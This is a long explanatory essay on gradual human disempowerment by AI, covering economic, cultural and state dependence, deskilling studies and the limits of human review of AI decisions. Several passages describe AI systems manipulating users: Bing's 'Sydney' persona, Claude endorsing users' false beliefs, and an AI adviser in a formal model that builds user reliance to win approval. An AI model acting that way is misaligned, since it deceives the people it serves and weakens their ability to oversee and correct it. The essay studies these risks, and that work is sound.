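The imagined city could have reached this point without ever voting to hand over control. Suppose the housing office bought a program to sort applications, and it worked so well that officers checked fewer and fewer of its rankings. When officers retired, the council saved their salaries by not replacing them. New councillors had never watched a person allocate a flat, and after fifteen years nobody in the building knew how to run the scheme by hand or change the ranking. Each step saved money or shortened the queue, and none took away anything residents would have missed at the time.

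Gradual disempowerment is the same process across a whole society. People lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without anyone seizing power or even wanting or intending the result. Most warnings about AI catastrophe describe a more sudden, deliberate takeover by an AI system or a group of people who control one.

### Joy's essay and Kaczynski's passage

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. It quotes at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured more than twenty between 1978 and 1995. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought the argument still needed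 an answer.

Kaczynski suggests that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept every decision the machines made, even though people never chose to hand over power and the machines never seized it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

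Kaczynski offered no evidence for this, and his account relies almost entirely on complexity. It doesn't explain why people who could see and still understand what was happening would fail to stop it. A more recent version of the argument tries to explain this on the grounds that the institutions around those people would no longer need them.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out that version in six steps.

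1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. They do so partly because people steer them through explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. AI that replaces people removes that need, and this in turn weakens the explicit controls.
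4. Where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The institutions influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one speeds its loss in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to keep themselves alive.

The argument is original mainly in what it claims about rulers' need for people. The effect of being needed is harder to notice than an election because no society has ever been without it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, so cruel regimes of the past faced some limit on how badly they could treat everyone at once. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit.

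Being needed is not enough to give people influence. Plantations in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had no say in anything. People must also be able to withhold what others need from them, which strikers and taxpayers can sometimes do but enslaved people could do only at terrible risk. AI could still reduce people's influence, because they gain little by withholding labour that a machine can replace.

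### The economy

Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom work because they want to buy things themselves. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain why markets mostly produce what people want. Consumers have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of that output for more than a century.

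If AI systems do the work instead, the money goes mainly to whoever owns them. A strike loses its force when the employer can carry on without staff, and a boycott by people with shrinking incomes costs a company less. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly every mental task, including any new ones they might move on to.

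Competition pushes companies in this direction whatever their managers would prefer. A firm whose staff review every investment decision may lose to one that lets its AI system act at once. Employers also pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people, while software carries few such costs. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so fewer people can do the job when an employer looks for one. (Those who keep the job may lose some of their skill by leaving its exercise to a machine.)

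Companies might not stop all this for their own sake, even though workers without wages make poor customers, because AI-run firms could also sell to one another. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because the deals go through faster. Such firms could buy chips, electricity and data centres from each other in enormous quantities, and total output would grow.

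People might still live well in such an economy, on dividends or payments from the state, while directing less and less of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is more speculative than the rest of the argument. People would presumably notice it, though the milder form would be harder to notice. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise as machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore not count against the theory, which makes it harder to test.

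### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture. Beliefs, stories and customs compete to spread, and harmful ones often succeed. But until now they could spread only through people, which set a rough limit on the damage. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually have no believers left.

AI systems can write stories, pass them on and read them, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. The nearest thing to an example so far is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was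 small, and people spread much of the material themselves because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case shows only that such a feedback loop can start.

People may turn to AI for company, advice and news because it is cheap and endlessly patient. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Indigenous peoples in North America to show what relative disempowerment in culture might look like. These peoples' artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art could likewise flourish with little influence on what most people see and believe.

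Culture is the weakest of the three cases. Votes and wages can be counted, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If a generation were content with AI-written stories, that would therefore prove little about whether people still had a say, as with residents who have grown used to the housing system's rules.

### The state

States have needed their people for money, force and carrying out the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence did much to make governments more responsive. A government that needed a motivated army and an educated workforce had reason to extend rights and build schools. Kulveit and colleagues add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

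The people who carry out a government's orders can also refuse them. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, and an official may bend a rule that would plainly wrong the person in front of her. If AI systems watched the streets, controlled weapons and processed claims, a government would depend on fewer people who could refuse. AI systems could also spot unrest early enough to prevent it, which would weaken the threat of revolt. They might also come to draft and interpret so much of the law that citizens, and even politicians, would have to ask an AI system to find out what it required.

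None of this has to look like tyranny. Elections would continue, and ministers would still sign the laws. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and services might improve, much as they did in the imagined city.

### A treasury that lives on five companies

Public revenue shows the loss of need most clearly. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, with 80 billion from taxes on wages, 15 billion from ordinary companies and 5 billion from five AI firms that pay 1 billion each. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government still raises 100 billion, but now 15 billion comes from taxes on wages, 5 billion from ordinary companies and 80 billion from the five AI firms, or 16 billion each.

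Now suppose the government neglects schools and clinics so badly that total wages fall by a tenth. This costs the treasury 8 billion in the early years but only 1.5 billion after the change. If one of the five AI firms moves abroad, the treasury loses 1 billion in the early years and 16 billion after the change. Losing a firm used to cost an eighth as much as the fall in wages, and now costs more than ten times as much. Even an honest finance minister could then find power stations for data centres more urgent than schools.

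The change in revenue may do limited harm as long as elections are fair and politicians want to win them, because citizens still have their votes and far outnumber AI firms. But the change also weakens some of the government's reasons to keep elections fair. When taxes on wages funded the state, a government that cancelled an election risked strikes and tax refusal that could have bankrupted it within months. After the change, the same protests would barely reduce its income.

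Many citizens who have lost their wages would meanwhile come to depend on public payments, and a government could threaten to cut those payments in districts that vote against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that redistribution protects people the economy no longer needs by making them rely on a government that also needs them less than before.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend mainly on income that doesn't come from their citizens, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments become more independent of their citizens when they need them less. Where people pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy.

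Independent research supports this only in part. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Low taxes, generous spending and spending on security forces seemed to be part of the reason. However, many oil states had been undemocratic before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them less democratic.

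In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil did begin to hold back democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments took the profits that foreign companies had previously kept. That timing fits the argument about revenue quite well, though Norway fits it less neatly. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. It also went on taxing its citizens heavily and put much of the oil money into a public fund. Overall, the evidence suggests that such income helps autocrats stay in power more than it undermines established democracies.

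Comparing AI to oil probably understates the risk. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could remove that need too. AI firms, unlike oilfields, can also move abroad and lobby ministers, so a government that depends on their taxes may end up answering to them.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three institutions can influence one another harmfully as easily as helpfully, so we can't count on voters to restrain companies or on public opinion to restrain governments. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company that has replaced its staff could likewise spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules and persuading the public that the existing ones are old-fashioned. Looser rules would let it replace more people and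 earn more.

Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere, as public payments do in the country with five AI firms. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by deciding what may circulate, but it would then have more power over what citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct votes would give them more control over the state, but it would make the state more vulnerable to anyone who can sway their votes. Each of these measures has some use, but each makes people depend more on an institution under the same pressure to replace them.

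These pressures also act between countries. A country that keeps people in charge may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries with the strongest economies would then be those whose citizens have the least power. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together. This may be too pessimistic. Rich countries have had shorter working weeks and stronger unions for generations without being overtaken by rivals that treat workers more harshly, although those rivals also needed human workers, and a country that relies on AI might not.

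### How Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk differs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event sets off a catastrophe. Its example, the replacement of human workers, is a separate idea worth keeping apart from the first.

The idea that disruptions build up comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In Jedlička's summary of her account (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), the accumulating harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. No single harm is catastrophic, but together they leave society too fragile to survive a shock. For example, a cyberattack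 on the power grid would be much more dangerous in a country where years of faked broadcasts had taught people to ignore official instructions.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everybody would recognise. Gradual disempowerment can happen without one, and institutions may work better than ever while people lose their influence over them. The imagined city, with its short waits and honest allocations, has no accumulative problem. The remedies also differ, because backup systems and better security would make a society more resilient but wouldn't give anybody a say.

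### Would people simply let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that people are strangely passive in both accounts. Each includes feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that would slow the process. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that these responses can redirect or reverse a technological trend. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In his view, AI has already provoked hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and strikes in the creative industries, and many of the workers it now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

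He also objects to the assumption that the process would be much the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States leaves more to the market. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths, not all of them peaceful. He imagines open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has pushed aside.

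This is a good objection to gradual disempowerment as a forecast, since people seem unlikely to lose their say steadily without serious resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to explain how AI-equipped police might prevent it, and they say little about the years before the police have such equipment.

But resistance works best while somebody still needs the people who resist. Jedlička cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. They won some, largely because the studios couldn't yet make their programmes without them. The Luddites had much less to bargain with, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. His mechanisms therefore matter most early on, when employers and governments still depend on people. Those who organise then can secure rules that outlast the dependence, but if they wait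 until the loss is obvious, they may have little left to bargain with. Neither side has much evidence about whether people will organise in time.

### Could aligned assistants protect their users?

If everyone had an AI assistant that faithfully pursued its user's interests, people might not need to be useful to anyone to keep their say. The assistants could read new laws, negotiate with companies, expose manipulation and tell their users when to object. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to speak for people and keep pace with other AI systems.

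They nevertheless deny that aligning individual systems is enough. Suppose a shopkeeper asks her AI assistant whether to replace her two employees with AI. Her competitors already have, and she'll go bankrupt if she doesn't, so a loyal assistant tells her to go ahead. Ten thousand other shopkeepers get the same advice from their assistants. Each assistant has served its user well, but together they have helped to remove the workers' bargaining power. Even if a worker has an assistant that argues very well for her, employers may still not need her.

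The proposal would work better if the assistants cooperated. The assistants of ten thousand shopkeepers might quickly negotiate an agreement to keep the shops' staff, which the shopkeepers couldn't easily do themselves. This would address the problem of everyone acting alone, but it would still need a way to enforce the agreement and some protection against companies with more capable assistants. Users might also come to depend on whoever makes the assistants, as Danaher worries.

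### Owners and voters

Another objection is that people can't lose control of AI because the law would still be on their side. AI systems don't vote, and people own the companies that run them. On this view, if AI makes those companies enormously valuable, their owners will become richer and more powerful, and voters can tax them.

Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that legal ownership can survive a loss of influence, but the aristocrats lost their influence to other people, not to the assets they owned. The conclusion that people as a whole lose power also depends on owners leaving decisions to AI systems that they can no longer follow. Those owners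 would keep formal control without effective control, like a shareholder who is satisfied with the dividends but can't understand the accounts.

Most people could lose their say well before that point. People who own no shares gain nothing from shareholders' legal power. In the passage that Joy quoted, Kaczynski also wrote that if people kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need everyone else's work. So the objection answers the claim that humanity would lose control to AI fairly well, but it is a poor reply to the claim that most people would lose control of their societies.

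Votes are a better defence, because nearly every adult in a democracy has one. While the state still depends on voters' wages, they could require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue and restrict what AI systems may own. Once a society relies on AI systems, going back becomes difficult, and a law that permits it may not help much.

### What experts and large companies say

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. One of the risks was "loss of human agency", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems reducing people's control. The experts did not place it among the five most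 severe risks, but they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

These figures are a poor test of gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a process that may take decades, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to picture severe harm from attacks than from slow social change. The study also splits the process across several categories. Two of the five most severe risks are part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Without new precautions, the experts gave the concentration of power among those who control AI an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition that leads developers and states to neglect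 safety a chance of nearly 17%. But the experts had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most.

Large companies rarely mention the loss of human agency in their public documents. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and of another 100 chosen at random from the next 900, for mentions of the same 24 risks. Only 4 of the 100 largest acknowledged loss of human agency, all of them in the information sector, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. Across the largest thousand, an estimated 0.4% acknowledged loss of human agency, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 3.1%. None of the 100 largest acknowledged the concentration of power. Meanwhile, AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026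 to 42% in August, according to US Census figures cited in the study.

The study measured what companies say in public, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported taking some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk it addressed. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange. Companies write annual reports largely for investors, and a company that replaces its staff with AI may well count that as a saving. The risk falls on society as a whole, so no single company has much reason to report it, and silence about it isn't necessarily negligence.

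## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

The imagined city lost its housing officers to retirement. Even if it had kept them all, they could have become poor judges of housing applications after some years of having a program rank the applications for them. If such deskilling is common, a right to override AI decisions may become less useful with every year that people work alongside the systems, even if everyone keeps their job. The evidence so far comes mostly from small or short studies, and they don't all agree.

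### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It included only colonoscopies performed without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

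Doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so a real fall of this size would matter. But the study only compared one period with another, and a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

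A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first. The six experienced doctors showed no clear change, with rates of 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

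Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues think timing might explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, deskilling may be a habit that wears off. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen while the software was running. A doctor who expects the software to show a box on the screen may search less actively, then go back to searching once she knows it won't.

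The two results are partly compatible. The odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for experienced doctors in the Norwegian one. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely given the Norwegian figures, but a drop of about 15% in the odds would fit both. The comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps that the doctor judged large enough. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a modest change in that group hard to detect.

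Even a temporary effect would matter for human oversight, because an official who reviews an AI system's decisions works with it all week, as the Polish doctors did, and never has a period of working without it.

### People who learn with AI

Experienced doctors who rely on AI may lose a skill, but people who are still learning may never acquire it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI help, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one, while the hinting version did little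 harm. The exam followed soon after the practice, so the trial is better evidence of what students failed to learn that day than of any lasting decline.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern found repeatedly in other controlled experiments. People perform better on a task with AI help, but their later performance without it stays flat or falls. The result varies a good deal with how the help is designed.

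Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that could write the whole solution on request. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work.

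The widest gap was on debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz because anyone can look up syntax, and instead tested the skills a person needs to check code written by AI. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to debug.

How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assisted programmers into six groups.

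| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
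| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, twelve people used AI and learned about as much as those without it, or more, so AI help does not always prevent people from learning the skill.

It is unclear whether most people would choose the better ways of using AI. In one pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. In the main trial, the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which is roughly what many employers do. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with newer coding agents, because users who no longer have to think about what to ask have even less reason to understand the task.

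### What people hand over to a chatbot

People also ask AI systems whether a partner is treating them badly, or what to write to an estranged parent, and a test can't be used to score the answers to such questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

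Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead her to believe the land is only scrub, nudge her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't feel that way, or draft a public comment for her that fails to express her position.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, "severe" covers a chatbot that confirms a delusion or makes up information. For values, it means the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot. For actions, it means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of their life.

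Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

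The study also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted values. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

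Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more often than to conversations in general. This may be partly because people enjoy agreement. Claude most often distorted beliefs by emphatically endorsing what the user already thought, and many users had sought that endorsement. People also can't give a lower rating for a harm they haven't noticed. Ratings were above average even when a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may want to defer. That would be harder to fix, since a chatbot that refused to let them defer might also seem disrespectful.

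The study can't show that talking to Claude weakens anyone's judgement over time, because it didn't follow individual users from one conversation to the next. The rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and were studying their employer's product, and they used one of its models to classify the conversations. On a test set, the model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations, but the team published its prompts so others can run the same analysis on other chatbots. A third author, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so any bias in the team wouldn't necessarily favour the company.

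### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to describe how a person might come to depend on an AI system that can only give advice. Users may gradually stop overruling such a system, even though it seems safe because they can always ignore it. For example, a driver might stop checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, he still wants to go to the same places, but he follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

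The model tracks the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice, which Oberman writes as ε. After each round of advice it changes as follows:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades by itself and η is the amount by which a message builds it up. Flattering messages, for example, might have a high η. The last term, 1 − ε, is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. The adviser's incentive to build reliance then arises in five steps:

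1. The adviser aims for the user's approval in each round, as a chatbot does if its developer trains it on ratings.
2. A user who relies on the adviser questions it less, and so rates the same answer more highly.
3. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it costs some approval now.
4. It brings in a little more approval in every later round.
5. An adviser that maximises approval over the whole relationship will therefore build reliance whenever enough rounds remain to repay the cost.

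In Oberman's worked example, an adviser loses 0.1 units of approval by sending a new user a reliance-building message, which raises ε from 0 to 0.01. This adds 0.01 units to every later round, and each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains over the 14 later rounds add up to about 0.097 units, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds they add up to about 0.102, so an adviser with the same aim gains by sending the message. If the session has no limit and reliance never fades, Oberman's formula implies that the adviser will keep building reliance until the user follows it about 47% of the time. If delay reduces rewards by only 1% a round, that figure rises to about 90%.

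Suppose a regulator tests the adviser before launch. It passes because nobody relies on it yet, so no single message could change much of what users do. The result is correct, but the adviser's messages later change how much influence a single message has. A stricter test of the same kind would have the same problem.

Oberman finds that two other safeguards offer some protection. If ε has a cap that the conversation can't change, the user can lose only a limited amount of control from then on. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, because each relationship starts afresh. Both safeguards make the adviser less helpful, and neither reverses what the user has already done on its advice or restores skills she has lost through disuse. It is also hard to see how anyone would enforce a limit on how often people take advice.

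The model leaves out the possibility of using advice to make a better plan of one's own, which sensible people do all the time. Its user either follows the advice or does what he would have done anyway. High reliance isn't necessarily bad for him, since a driver who follows good directions gets home. Oberman measures what the user could still be sure of achieving if the adviser turned against him, and relates this to Pettit's idea that one can be unfree under a kindly master. Someone who cares only about results will find that measure too pessimistic. The assumption that reliance raises approval is plausible, and the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit it, but nobody has tested it directly.

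### From individuals to a society

Even if these effects are real, a society as a whole could keep its judgement. Most drivers can't repair a car, and this does little harm as long as there are mechanics. A society keeps a skill if enough people have it and the rest can find them when they need to. So a city might let most of its officials get out of practice if it kept a few dozen who could still assess an application from scratch.

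This defence is weaker if the specialists use AI as well. Mechanics still know how engines work even if their customers have forgotten, but doctors or programmers who all adopt similar software within a few years might lose the same skills together. Beginners also often learn by doing the routine work that AI now does, so a profession could look healthy for twenty years while its experts grew older and nobody learned enough to replace them.

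Nobody has the data to say whether relying on AI weakens people's judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Records of AI use cover millions of people, but they mostly show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but not on that scale. The paper says it does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society. Still, the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because the usual data would probably look much the same if AI were eroding learning.

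Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word "enfeeblement" for a society's growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves, and count it among the risks that arise even if every system behaves well. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report on a workshop where researchers debated whether handing tasks to AI frees people for harder thinking or leaves them dependent on whoever designs the systems. Viberg and colleagues accept that good AI feedback can strengthen learners' abilities, and that teachers could spend the time they save with their students.

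Oberman's remedies are less certain to work for a whole society. A cap on an AI adviser's influence protects users only if the adviser can't affect the cap, and the people who would set it also take advice from AI.

### The calculator objection

People have always lost skills to their tools, and most of these losses did little harm. Many adults have become slower at mental arithmetic since calculators arrived, and hardly anyone regrets it. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about GPS and navigating by the stars. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. The Polish doctors and the programmers may just have been losing another skill that nobody will miss.

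That is probably true of much of what people now leave to AI. But calculators are unusually safe to rely on. They almost never make mistakes, anyone can check one against another, and a new one costs very little. The user also chooses which sum to do. A cashier who can't add up quickly still knows that three coffees don't cost four hundred pounds, so she has kept the skill she needs to spot an error.

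Losing a skill matters when people would need it to notice that a system is failing, or to do the work themselves if the system stopped. In the imagined city, officers can safely forget how to sort ten thousand applications by waiting time, a skill like long division, but they still need to recognise when the system has got an applicant's disability wrong, and to know how to allocate flats for a few months while someone repairs it.

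By this standard, the Polish result is less alarming than it looks if doctors always have the software and find at least as many adenomas with it as they used to find alone. Doctors still need their own skill when the software breaks down or is used on unfamiliar cases. Pedersen and colleagues mention that patients with inflammatory bowel disease may have abnormal tissue of a kind missing from the software's training data. The programming result is more worrying, even though it comes from a single short trial, because debugging is the skill of noticing that something has gone wrong.

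A second AI system could check the first one's decisions. This might work well for factual errors, as long as the two systems don't tend to make the same mistakes. It helps less when they differ on whether a refusal was fair, because somebody has to decide between them, and that takes judgement that officers may have stopped practising. The city could keep officers in practice by having them decide a random sample of applications before they see the system's ranking. That would take staff time, and some of their decisions might be worse than the system's, but the council would find out whether its officers could still do the job.

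## Can a human reviewer correct an AI system's decisions?

Suppose the imagined city has kept its officers in practice, so each can still assess an application from scratch, and the council lets any officer override an allocation before the family gets its letter. Whether this protects anyone depends on what an officer does in the few minutes she has the system's decision on her screen.

### What a reviewer needs

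To correct a bad decision, a reviewer needs:

1. time to look at the case before the decision takes effect
2. information that doesn't come from the system she is checking
3. enough skill to recognise a bad decision
4. authority to change it
5. a reason to use that authority, or at least no penalty for using it.

An override that lacks most of these gives only formal control. With 4,000 allocations a month, for example, two officers have about four minutes for each. If they see only the system's summary of a file, they can check the decision against the summary but can't tell whether the summary describes the family accurately. An officer with a daily target also falls behind every time she reopens a case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises that overriding a decision should not harm a reviewer's career "under a throughput metric".

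Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show how badly an override can fail even with professionals at the controls. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS wasn't AI, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column or disconnect the motor it used.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times and then handed over to his first officer, who couldn't hold the nose up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew probably didn't know it existed, and several other warnings were going off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. A US congressional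 investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

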